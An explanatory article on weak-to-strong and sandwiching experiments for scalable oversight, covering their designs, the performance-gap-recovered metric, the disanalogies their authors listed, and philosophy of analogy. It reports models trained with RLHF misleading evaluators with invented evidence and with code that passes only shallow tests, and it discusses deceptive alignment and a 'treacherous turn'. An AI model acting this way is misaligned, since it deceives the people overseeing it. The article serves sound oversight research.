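# Acknowledged disanalogies in weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

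## What are weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments?

Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments use existing AI models to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task in hand. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large language model on labels produced by a much smaller one. In a sandwiching experiment, people without expertise in a subject try to get reliable answers from a model that has more of the relevant knowledge than they do, and experts check the result afterwards. The researchers who developed these designs also published lists of disanalogies, or ways in which an experiment differs from the situation it is meant to inform us about.

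### Why human judgment becomes an unreliable training signal

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then finetune it, or train it further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A widely used form of finetuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model.

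This procedure optimizes for evaluators' approval, not directly for correctness, and the two coincide only as long as evaluators can tell good work from bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when evaluators cannot quite do so. They applied RLHF to two fairly small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers had correct answers and full sets of program tests, so they could compare approval with correctness.

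Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and, depending on the reward model, by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the answers. Correctness hardly changed in either case. Among wrong outputs, the share that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points for answers and 18 for programs. After training, and without being asked to, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote partly faulty code that still passed the simple tests evaluators thought to run. The models were small by present standards and the evaluators had little time, so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in current systems. But a time limit also makes an evaluator less capable than the task requires, which is the condition of interest here.

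More time would have helped those evaluators, but it would not help with output that humans are unable to assess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no person could reliably judge to be safe to run or faithful to the user's intentions. In 2023 the example was hypothetical. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The AI-written prose draft ran to 250,000 pages, according to Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*, and Alpöge decided against posting it.

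Formal mathematics is a favorable case because a machine can check work that people cannot. Developers have no such checker for much of what they want from a model, such as honest answers, plans without harmful side effects, and software that does what its user meant. Training for those qualities still depends on human judgment.

### Why the problem is hard to study in advance

When Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities. Techniques for supervising such a system were therefore often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models available, since a competent person could judge the output unaided. Burns and colleagues saw a similar gap in the earlier literature. Some researchers had directly studied how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, but mostly in theory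 or on toy problems. Others had tested human supervision of real models, but those models were weaker than the people supervising them, so the central difficulty did not arise.

More capable models remove only part of this obstacle, because scoring an experiment on supervision also requires someone to have the right answers. On a task that is beyond everyone, the experimenters may be unable to tell a model that answers correctly from one that gives convincing wrong answers. Both designs therefore use tasks for which the experimenters have ground truth (the correct labels) or experts can supply a trustworthy verdict. The experimenters then withhold that information from whoever plays the part of the human supervisor.

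### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, worked with base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. For each task they did three things:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on ground truth. This model is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on examples that it had not seen during training are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
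2. They finetuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels.
3. They finetuned the same large model on ground truth instead. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its labels are correct.

For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half, trained the weak supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and had it label another 50,000. The separation matters because a supervisor that labeled its own training examples could partly repeat the correct answers it had learned, and the student would receive better supervision than the small model can really give.

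In this analogy, the small model represents human supervisors and the large one represents a future superhuman model. The gap in capability between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2019 and 2023, represents the gap between people and the systems they may one day have to supervise.

Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors, so it is not obvious that the student could do better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simply fitting those labels should lead to perfect imitation. They hoped the student could still do better because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts film reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones and gets the sarcastic reviews wrong. A student trained on its labels might learn to rely on surface wording, as the supervisor does. Or it might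 infer from the many correct labels that the task is to identify the reviewer's opinion, and then classify the sarcastic reviews correctly because it could already recognize sarcasm. In the second case, the student learns from the weak labels only which of its existing abilities to apply.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can outperform that supervisor. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. The argument for using flawed human supervision on superhuman models is largely that people would not need to teach such a model what good code or an honest answer is, only to elicit what it had already learned.

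### Measuring how much of the gap a student recovers

The team summarized each experiment with a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 70%, and the strong ceiling 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

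PGR is a relative measure, so it can rank students differently from accuracy. With the same 60% supervisor, a student that reached 72% under a ceiling of 90% would be more accurate than the one above, but its PGR would be only 0.4. PGR is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the gap is four points, each additional point of student accuracy raises the PGR by 0.25. A high PGR means that weak labels brought out most of what correct labels would have in that model on that task, but the model may still not be good enough to rely on.

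The calculation also requires ground truth twice, once to train the ceiling model and once to score all three models. People supervising a superhuman system on questions they cannot answer could not do this calculation.

### What plain finetuning achieved in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets covering ethics, common sense, inference, sentiment and other subjects. The team converted them all into two-way choices with roughly balanced classes, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In the chess task, the model saw a puzzle position and predicted the best next move. In the reward modeling task, which used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT, the model predicted which of two responses a human rater had preferred. The team measured only how accurate these predictions were and did not train an assistant against the resulting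 reward models.

In nearly every combination of task and model sizes, the student outperformed its supervisor, but the size of the gain varied a great deal.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Typically about half, with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | PGR fell |
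| Reward modeling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

Even the language result depended on which supervisor and student were paired. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median across datasets was about 25%. The team raised it to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions.

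The results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to actual practice, since RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues found the overall picture encouraging because generalization beyond the supervisor was so widespread, but they concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They had no settled explanation for why the results on reward modeling differed from those on the language tasks.

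Those figures are now a historical baseline, but researchers still use the design. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which the weak supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters and the strong student was a base model with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The team picked this problem partly because progress is easy to grade. An agent can submit its predictions and get a PGR score back without a person assessing the work, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes another way to get high scores, a filter that uses the weak supervisor's internal activations to predict which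 of its labels are correct. Students trained on the labels that passed the filter came close to ground-truth performance on multiple-choice questions, mathematical problems and chess puzzles.

Two related approaches avoid relying on a weak supervisor's labels for hard examples. In easy-to-hard generalization, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) define it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, researchers train a model on easy examples with reliable labels and hope that it also does well on hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a set of answers that a model treats as mutually consistent, then finetuned the same model on them.

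### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, using GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, as the main example. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of medical text, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But when a user asked about symptoms, it was liable to respond the way one of those strangers would. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get the best advice it can give, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

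Cotra proposed choosing a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to train or question the model so that it performs as well as the more capable group could have made it perform. Cotra's other examples included people who cannot program supervising a model that writes short functions, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising a model that translates between them.

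Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, worked this idea out into an experimental program and ran a first, simplified test, in which people who could chat with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Their design has three parties:

- **The non-expert participants** understand the task and want it done well, but lack some knowledge or skill that they would need to do it, or to judge the model's work, without help.
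- **The model** has most or all of the necessary knowledge, but does not reliably apply it when somebody simply asks.
- **The expert evaluators** can judge the task properly. They take part only at the end of each cycle, and the non-experts may not use any help from them before that, including anything they have already written.

The non-experts may not use any expert material, because a medical textbook, for example, would give them the expertise that the experiment is supposed to deprive them of.

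Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as finetuning on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable of the task but performs poorly when simply prompted. This definition of misalignment is narrower than many others in AI safety and does not require the model to have aims of its own. Weak-to-strong experiments measure a similar gap, between what a model does under the available supervision and what it could do under good supervision.

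Bowman and colleagues added two loops to Cotra's outline. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, check its behavior, and try again until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts then examine the result and compare it with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision technique based on the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any technique of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

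In the medical case, the non-experts might ask the model each question in many different wordings and accept only advice that stays the same and comes with plausible evidence. Suppose they do this until they are satisfied, and clinicians then find that the model consistently recommends an outdated treatment because many older texts recommend it. The non-experts could not have noticed this, since their only test was whether the answers agreed. The researchers would then look for a technique that catches this kind of error.

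Researchers can accept repeated failure in these experiments because the experts catch mistakes before they have consequences outside the experiment. The long-term aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop.

Researchers can test many techniques this way. The simplest is ordinary conversation with the model. In debate, a model argues for and against a proposed answer, and a person decides which side is right. In critique-based methods, a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work before a person rates it. Bowman and colleagues thought debate especially suitable for sandwiching because it pushes the model to make the best case it can for wrong answers, so participants have to deal with capable and misleading arguments even if the model is normally helpful.

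### Who stands in for whom

A typical weak-to-strong experiment leaves the errors in the weak supervisor's labels uncorrected and measures how far the strong student generalizes beyond them. In sandwiching, non-experts try to improve the supervision itself, usually with the model's help. The two approaches can be combined, since an improved supervisor still makes errors that a student would have to generalize beyond.

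Artificial sandwiching is a hybrid in which a weaker model replaces the non-expert people. It is more practical because researchers don't have to recruit, train and pay participants, and they can quickly run an experiment with any pair of models on any task for which they have labels.

| Part | Weak-to-strong experiment | Sandwiching experiment | Supervising a superhuman model |
|---|---|---|---|
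| Supervisor | Small model finetuned on correct labels | People without the relevant expertise | People, including the best experts |
| Supervised model | Larger model from pretraining | Model that knows more than the non-experts but performs less reliably than the experts | Model more capable than any person |
| Check on the result | Ground truth labels | Expert evaluators | None of comparable reliability |

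The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment therefore represent everyone, including today's leading specialists. A physician who serves as an expert evaluator in the medical experiment would be in the non-experts' position when supervising a model that knew far more medicine than any physician.

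## Which differences from the real problem did the authors list?

Burns and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues were open about how far their experiments fall short of the real problem, but they scattered their remarks over several sections and appendices. The items on their lists are of three kinds:

- A stand-in differs from its target. For example, a small model plays the part of a human supervisor and may make different mistakes from a person's.
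- The researchers simplified the protocol. They left out a step or a party to get a first experiment running, and somebody could put it back today.
- The plan assumes something untested. Even a perfect experimental result would help to make superhuman models safe only if certain other things were also true.

Some of the differences are simplifications that a fuller experiment can remove. Others arise because the experiments use a stand-in for a superhuman model, which nobody can yet replace with the real thing. Neither team sorted its list this way.

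### Differences in the weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues (2023) named two disanalogies, which they described briefly among the limitations in section 3 and more fully in section 6.1.

Burns and colleagues called the first difference imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers keep training them on human writing. A model trained on human labels might then predict the label a person would give, mistakes included, even when it could produce a better one. The strong students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of the small models that supervised them. Copying the supervisor may therefore have been easier to avoid in 2023 than it will be later, and Burns and colleagues warned that this could inflate the generalization they measured.

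The other difference is pretraining leakage. Much of what Burns and colleagues tested, such as simple science questions, probably appears in some form in the pretraining data, for instance on online forums. The strong student had therefore probably seen people perform the task well before the weak supervisor tried to elicit that performance. A superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. Its knowledge may be latent, meaning that it was acquired without imitating people who had it, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expected latent knowledge to be harder to elicit, so this difference could also make their results overly optimistic. They conjectured that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning, because prompts may work especially well on tasks that the model expects to come across in text. *On the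 Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that weak-to-strong generalization does not emerge without pretraining, which is a further reason to care what the pretraining data contain.

Burns and colleagues listed two more differences in Section 3, each in about a sentence. Today's weak models may make different types of errors from those people will make when they supervise superhuman systems. Future models may also have different inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that lead a learning system to one generalization when several fit its training data. Burns and colleagues did not predict in which direction either difference would change the results.

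In the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues cut the list in section 3 and kept only imitation saliency and pretraining leakage in the main text. In OpenAI's public announcement, they gave only one example, that future models may copy human errors more easily than current strong models copy weak models' errors.

The authors also simplified the protocol. For example, they used mostly binary tasks and left out the reinforcement learning step, and in section 6.2.1 they listed both as issues for future work. In a footnote, they disclosed that they had checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, which real supervisors could not do. To limit the effect of these checks, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

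### Differences in the first sandwiching test

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's design in two ways, which they set out in section 2 of their paper.

The first relaxation was to keep the model fixed. Participants could talk to it but could not finetune it or inspect its internal workings, so their goal was to get good answers in conversation, not to produce a model that performs well on its own. Because this restriction rules out many oversight strategies that might have worked, Bowman and colleagues regarded success under it as nearly as strong evidence as success in the full design. If people can reliably get good answers by talking to a model, developers could probably use those answers to train it further.

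The second relaxation was to use existing labels instead of experts. The team chose multiple-choice questions with known answers and scored the participants against the answer key. Without experts, they could not easily measure how well the model would have performed under the best available supervision, so they knew less precisely how much room for improvement remained.

In section 4 they gave six reasons not to conclude that plain conversation would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems:

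1. The two relaxations confine the result to unambiguous multiple-choice questions and a model that nobody finetunes further.
2. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide without help whether their method was reliable enough to use.
3. Conversation draws out only what the model will say when someone asks directly, and it may know a good deal more.
4. The team excluded two of the ten participants, who had outperformed the model without its help, and this made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless.
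5. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims and gave wrong answers with high confidence, which is unacceptable when the stakes are high.
6. Multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so the model had to some extent been through supervised training for the task.

The familiarity of multiple-choice questions raises much the same concern as pretraining leakage, which Burns and colleagues named a year later. The confident wrong answers are a shortcoming of the technique rather than a difference from the real problem. They would still be a shortcoming if the experiment matched the real problem exactly.

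The team revealed the answers to participants, but partly guarded against the effect on the comparison by having them finish all the questions with the model's help before starting those without it. Anything participants learned would therefore have raised their unaided scores and made the model look less helpful. However, they could still use the answers to see which strategies worked, and real supervisors would have no answer key.

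### Assumptions of the wider plan

The third kind of item comes mostly from Appendix G of the weak-to-strong paper, where Burns and colleagues explain what they wanted the technique for. Under the plan they adopted, developers would first build a model capable of doing alignment research. They would align that model with the best techniques available, test it, and then have it work out how to align far more capable systems. Weak-to-strong training was to help align the first such model. In Appendix G.3 the authors listed six assumptions of a plan of this sort, in addition to the disanalogies above:

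1. Base models are not deceptively aligned. They will be highly intelligent but will lack long-term goals, and so will have no reason to feign good behavior.
2. Elicited concepts are robust enough, or do not need to be. Either a little optimization against them suffices, or researchers can make them withstand more.
3. The relevant concepts are natural to the model. It has a concept such as honesty that extends beyond human understanding in a way people would endorse, and that training can feasibly elicit.
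4. Progress is gradual. Somewhat superhuman models will be around for long enough to help solve the rest of the problem before anything catastrophic happens.
5. Moderately superhuman models are sufficient. The first models able to automate alignment research will be ahead of their supervisors by a limited margin, say at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute.
6. Nobody needs to solve human values first. Developers can align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes without settling hard philosophical questions.

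The robustness assumption concerns how the student model is used after a weak-to-strong experiment normally ends. A student may judge ordinary answers accurately and still fail as a reward model, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers and may find ones the student overrates. Burns and colleagues mentioned a less demanding use, in which people question the student by hand and never optimize against its judgments.

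Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Burns and colleagues tested gaps of up to seven orders of magnitude, so if this assumption is right, the gap that matters lies within the range they studied. But people have no training compute in this sense, so we can't easily say how many orders of magnitude separate them from a given model.

The authors said they did not consider these assumptions valid by default. They wanted researchers to test them, work to make them true, or prepare for the possibility that they are false. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues left out that statement and added a seventh assumption, that people will use aligned AI wisely. They meant that the plan does not address rogue actors who obtain superhuman AI or the social disruption that many very capable systems could cause.

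In the LessWrong comments on *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization*, one reader disputed the assumption about human values, objecting that the superhuman researcher would probably have to solve hard philosophical problems itself and that people might not be able to tell whether it had succeeded. Another replied that solving them might be unnecessary if people used the model only for uncontroversial purposes such as extending life. The assumption covers only the alignment of the first such model, so the objection doesn't quite contradict it, but it does mean that the difficulty could return when that model begins its research.

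Sandwiching has a similar gap with deception. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra conceded that her proposed projects were not designed to detect a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves helpfully because it knows it is in training and causes harm later. She thought milder forms of treachery would probably appear first and that researchers could study those. In their introduction, Bowman and colleagues mentioned models that intentionally mislead people, but they did not include this among the six reasons.

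### The items side by side

In the table below, "too optimistic" means the authors expected the difference to make supervision look easier or more successful than it would be in the real problem.

| Item | Source | Kind | Bias the authors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation saliency | Burns and colleagues, sections 3 and 6.1 | Stand-in | Too optimistic |
| Pretraining leakage | Burns and colleagues, sections 3 and 6.1 | Stand-in | Too optimistic, more so for prompting |
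| Error types unlike human ones | Burns and colleagues, section 3 | Stand-in | No direction given |
| Unknown inductive biases | Burns and colleagues, section 3 | Stand-in | No direction given |
| Simple tasks, no reinforcement learning | Burns and colleagues, section 6.2.1 | Simplification | No direction given |
| Six assumptions | Burns and colleagues, Appendix G.3 | Plan | None in the measurements, but the plan may fail |
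| Fixed model | Bowman and colleagues, sections 2 and 4 | Simplification | Too pessimistic, if anything |
| Labels in place of experts | Bowman and colleagues, sections 2 and 4 | Simplification | No direction given, less exact measurement |
| Answers revealed to participants | Bowman and colleagues, sections 3.3 and 4 | Simplification | Too optimistic |
| Only direct questioning of the model | Bowman and colleagues, section 4 | Simplification | Too pessimistic |
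| Two strong participants excluded | Bowman and colleagues, section 4 | Stand-in | Too optimistic |
| Familiar question format | Bowman and colleagues, section 4 | Stand-in | Too optimistic, by implication |

Both of the named weak-to-strong disanalogies make the results look better than they would on the real problem. Some of the sandwiching disanalogies do the same, while others make the results look worse. Nobody can calculate the net bias, because the authors gave at most the direction of each effect, not its size.

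### Why list differences, and how to check them

Burns and colleagues reasoned in Appendix F that even one failure to align a superhuman model could be catastrophic, so researchers have to solve the problem before it becomes serious. But a new and unexpected capability could later make work on today's systems worthless.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" mainly recommends building increasingly analogous setups and listing the remaining disanalogies. It calls a setup analogous if the results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future, so that later experiments would probably give qualitatively similar results. The paper claims only to have removed one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, the use of supervisors more capable than the model.

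They also advised researchers to write down the key assumptions behind a result, including the implicit ones, to make it easier to recognize when the result might no longer hold. This is also useful for alignment plans, because plans that look different often depend on closely related assumptions and may therefore fail together, and because it is often unclear which problems a plan is meant to solve and which it assumes are harmless.

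To find out how much each difference matters, Burns and colleagues recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption or a feature of the setup and checking whether the result changes. Nobody knows exactly what future models will be like, so a finding that holds under many different sets of assumptions deserves more trust than one from a single setup, however carefully chosen. In an initial test, they kept the share of wrong labels constant but varied which examples were mislabeled, and the student models' performance varied widely.

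The rest of the appendix is about choosing and revising methods. The authors preferred finetuning to prompting because they expected it to keep working on superhuman models. They saw usefulness today as a sign that a method is on the right track, but warned that alignment researchers often pursue it at the expense of realism. They planned to revise the setup if pretrained language models stopped being the dominant kind of AI.

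In section 6.2.1 they proposed extending the experiments to complicated generative tasks, training a model against a reward model learned from weak labels, testing the conjecture about prompting, and looking for disanalogies they had missed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) is an example of the last. It examines what happens when the supervisor's training data differ from the student's, and its method lets the student learn how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors.

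The most direct way Burns and colleagues proposed to check the small model as a stand-in for humans was to have third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest current models. If the results were qualitatively similar to those with small models, the difference between human and machine errors would probably not be severe. The check would also be relevant to imitation saliency, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict a child's mistakes. In the conference version, they also suggested collecting weak labels from people working outside their expertise, who would be much like the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment. Pretraining leakage would remain with either group, because some people can still answer the questions and may have done so in writing.

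## When does a difference undermine a conclusion?

The same difference can undermine one conclusion from an experiment without affecting another. Suppose future models copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 did. A forecast that weak labels will recover half of the performance gap would then be too high, but GPT-4 would still have outperformed a GPT-2-level supervisor. To use the lists of disanalogies, a reader therefore has to work out what each conclusion depends on. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of reasoning for computer simulations, laboratory animals and other stand-ins.

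### Judging an experiment by its purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker defended an adequacy-for-purpose view, which holds that scientists should judge a model by whether it serves a particular use, not by how closely it resembles its target overall. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives an example from climate science, where researchers gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

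Parker distinguishes success in a single use from reliability across a type of use. A storm surge model is reliable in this sense if the usual forecasters, using their usual method in normal circumstances, are very likely to predict correctly whether the water will exceed a hazardous level. Similarly, a weak-to-strong experiment might correctly predict the outcome of one later training run and still be a poor guide to such runs in general.

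Parker argues that adequacy also depends on the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, and that all of these have to fit together with the model and its target. Forecasters can make good use of a weather model with a known bias because they can correct its output afterwards. If developers knew that a weak-to-strong experiment inflated the PGR by exactly 20 points, they could subtract the 20 points and the result would be just as useful, but for the listed disanalogies they know at most the direction of the bias.

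The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate is to try it in its intended use, but this is often impossible or too dangerous. Parker's example is a simulation of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can test it on other materials in other places, but if the terrain there is simpler than around the reactor, good results give only weak support. Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments are indirect tests of this kind.

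In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objected that such views can work poorly when the people who generate data are not the people who use it. That is often the case here, as a developer may want to use a published result to support a conclusion the experimenters never meant it to support. The developer can still ask whether the experiment is adequate for that conclusion, but has to state the conclusion first.

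### Known similarities, known differences and unknowns

Mary Hesse's 1966 account of analogy helps to sort the items on the lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) presents it alongside three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

- The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two systems.
- The negative analogy consists of the known differences.
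- The neutral analogy consists of features of the better-known system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other.

In the billiard-ball model of a gas, mass and velocity belong to the positive analogy and color to the negative (Religion Online, *Models in Science*).

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the positive analogy includes a supervisor less capable than the student, labels that contain mistakes, and a student with broad knowledge from pretraining. The negative analogy includes the two-way questions and the missing reinforcement learning step. Some of the disanalogies that Burns and colleagues listed are, strictly speaking, neutral, because researchers could still find, for instance, that people's errors or future models' inductive biases match those in the experiments.

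Counting similarities and differences would not settle much, because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. Hesse required a causal connection between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over to the target. She also required that the known differences include no essential property or causal relation of the better-known system. Reiss (2017) similarly calls a difference important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation in question. Which differences are important therefore depends on the question. Differences in digestion matter when researchers ask whether a substance that is toxic to one species will harm another, while differences in the banking system matter when economists ask whether more money will raise prices in another country.

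By this standard, both disanalogies that Burns and colleagues named are serious. They hoped a student could outperform its supervisor because it already has the ability to do the task and does not learn all the supervisor's mistakes. Pretraining leakage affects how easily training can draw out that ability, and imitation saliency affects how many of the mistakes the student learns. Other obvious differences, such as the fact that small models do not get tired, matter only if they change the labels.

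### The extrapolator's circle

To apply a causal test, researchers need to know something about causes in the target. But they use a stand-in because they know less about the target, as Hesse observed (quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*).

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In passages quoted in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel asks how anyone could know that a model and its target are alike in the relevant causes without already knowing the causal relationship in the target. Anyone who already knew that relationship wouldn't need the model.

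Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circle with a causal chain. Suppose that in one population X causes Z, and Z causes Y. Researchers want to know whether X also causes Y in a second population. If they checked both links there, they would have their answer without using the first population. In the weak-to-strong case, X is training on weak labels, Z is the student's use of what it already knows, and Y is answers better than the supervisor's. To check the whole chain in a superhuman model, researchers would have to score its answers to questions that no person can answer. If they could do that, they could supervise it with correct labels.

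Steel's solution is to compare the model and the target only at the stages where an important difference is most likely to appear. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice, and deliberately exposing people would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poisons down. At a late stage, mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better model for people.

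Scalable oversight researchers can also study one stage at a time. For example, they can measure how well current models predict people's mistakes. This requires human participants and questions with known answers, but no superhuman model.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps much with forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had developed liver cancer, so the task was to find out whether the exposure had caused the cancer. A forecast concerns an intervention that has not yet happened in the target, and features that matter may appear only when the target responds to it. Supervising broadly superhuman models is mostly a forecasting problem. Formal mathematics is a partial exception because computers can check its proofs. Researchers could train a model on human judgments of such proofs and measure how far it improves on those judgments, but they would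 still have to extrapolate from mathematics to honesty or safe code.

### Six conclusions from the same experiments

People draw at least six kinds of conclusion from weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments, and each depends on something different.

| Conclusion | Example | What has to carry over to the real case |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | GPT-4 outperformed a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nothing, if the claim concerns only the tested models |
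| It will have a certain size in future | Human labels will recover half of the gap | Everything that affects the size, unless developers can correct for it |
| Plain training on weak labels will fall short | Naive RLHF will scale poorly | An upper limit on performance |
| Method A beats method B | Adding a confidence term beats plain finetuning | The ranking of the methods |
| A given mechanism explains the effect | The student applies knowledge it already had | The causal process as well as the scores |
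| A method is safe to rely on | Developers can align a superhuman model this way | Consistent success, including in the worst cases |

None of the disanalogies can refute a claim that the effect exists in the tested models; only ordinary experimental errors could. Parker recommends falling back on a modest purpose like this, such as showing that something is possible, when nobody can establish a more ambitious one. Burns and colleagues were similarly modest when they called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

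A forecast of size requires much more. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ: the values of the relevant variables, the strength of their influence, and the basic causal structure. Suppose that smaller classes help pupils more where teachers are better. In the simple model that Khosrowi uses, the effect of a treatment is

effect = β + γW

Here W could be teacher quality, β is the part of the effect that does not depend on it, and γ is how strongly it changes the effect. An economist can adjust the forecast for a district with worse teachers by using a lower W, but the new forecast will be right only if β and γ are the same in both districts.

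In a weak-to-strong forecast, W might be the capability gap between supervisor and student. The sign of γ differs across the existing results, since a larger student raised the PGR on the language tasks but lowered it on chess. Anyone who extends one of these trends to superhuman models is assuming that the real task resembles the task that produced the trend, and that the causal structure stays the same, for instance that the model does not start giving wrong answers on purpose.

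Comparisons between methods are more robust, because only a bias that favors one method can change their ranking. With their largest students, Burns and colleagues found that prompting with a few weakly labeled examples matched or outperformed plain finetuning, but they suspected that pretraining leakage helped prompting more. As an invented example, suppose prompting would recover 30% of the gap in a superhuman model and finetuning 40%. If leakage adds 25 points to the first figure and 5 to the second, researchers will measure 55% for prompting and 45% for finetuning, and choose the wrong method.

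A positive PGR alone does not establish why a student outperformed its supervisor. The student may have recognized the intended task, or the supervisor's mistakes may simply have been too irregular to learn. If people's mistakes are more regular than those of small models, a student that benefited only from this irregularity would lose its advantage under human supervision.

To show that a method is safe to rely on, researchers need evidence that it works reliably across a type of use, in Parker's sense. A median PGR across 22 datasets is weak evidence of how the method performs on the worst of them. Burns and colleagues wrote that strong benchmark performance would not provide enough trust, and that researchers would also have to understand when and why their methods work. Safety also depends on the assumptions of the wider plan, which would remain untested even if the method scored perfectly.

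### Why the direction of bias matters

Researchers can sometimes draw a conclusion without knowing the size of a bias, as long as they know its direction. Let R be the PGR in an experiment, and let F be the PGR that the same method would reach with human supervisors and a superhuman model. The bias is

b = R − F

If the experiment is too easy, b is positive and R is an upper limit on F. This weakens hopeful conclusions and strengthens discouraging ones. A measured PGR of 80% doesn't show that the method will reach 80% in the real case, or even 50%. But a measured PGR of 10% means that the method will recover less than 10%.

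When an experiment is harder than the real problem, success is stronger evidence and failure is weaker evidence. The first sandwiching test, for example, kept the model fixed, so the participants' success is more impressive, but a failure would have been less informative.

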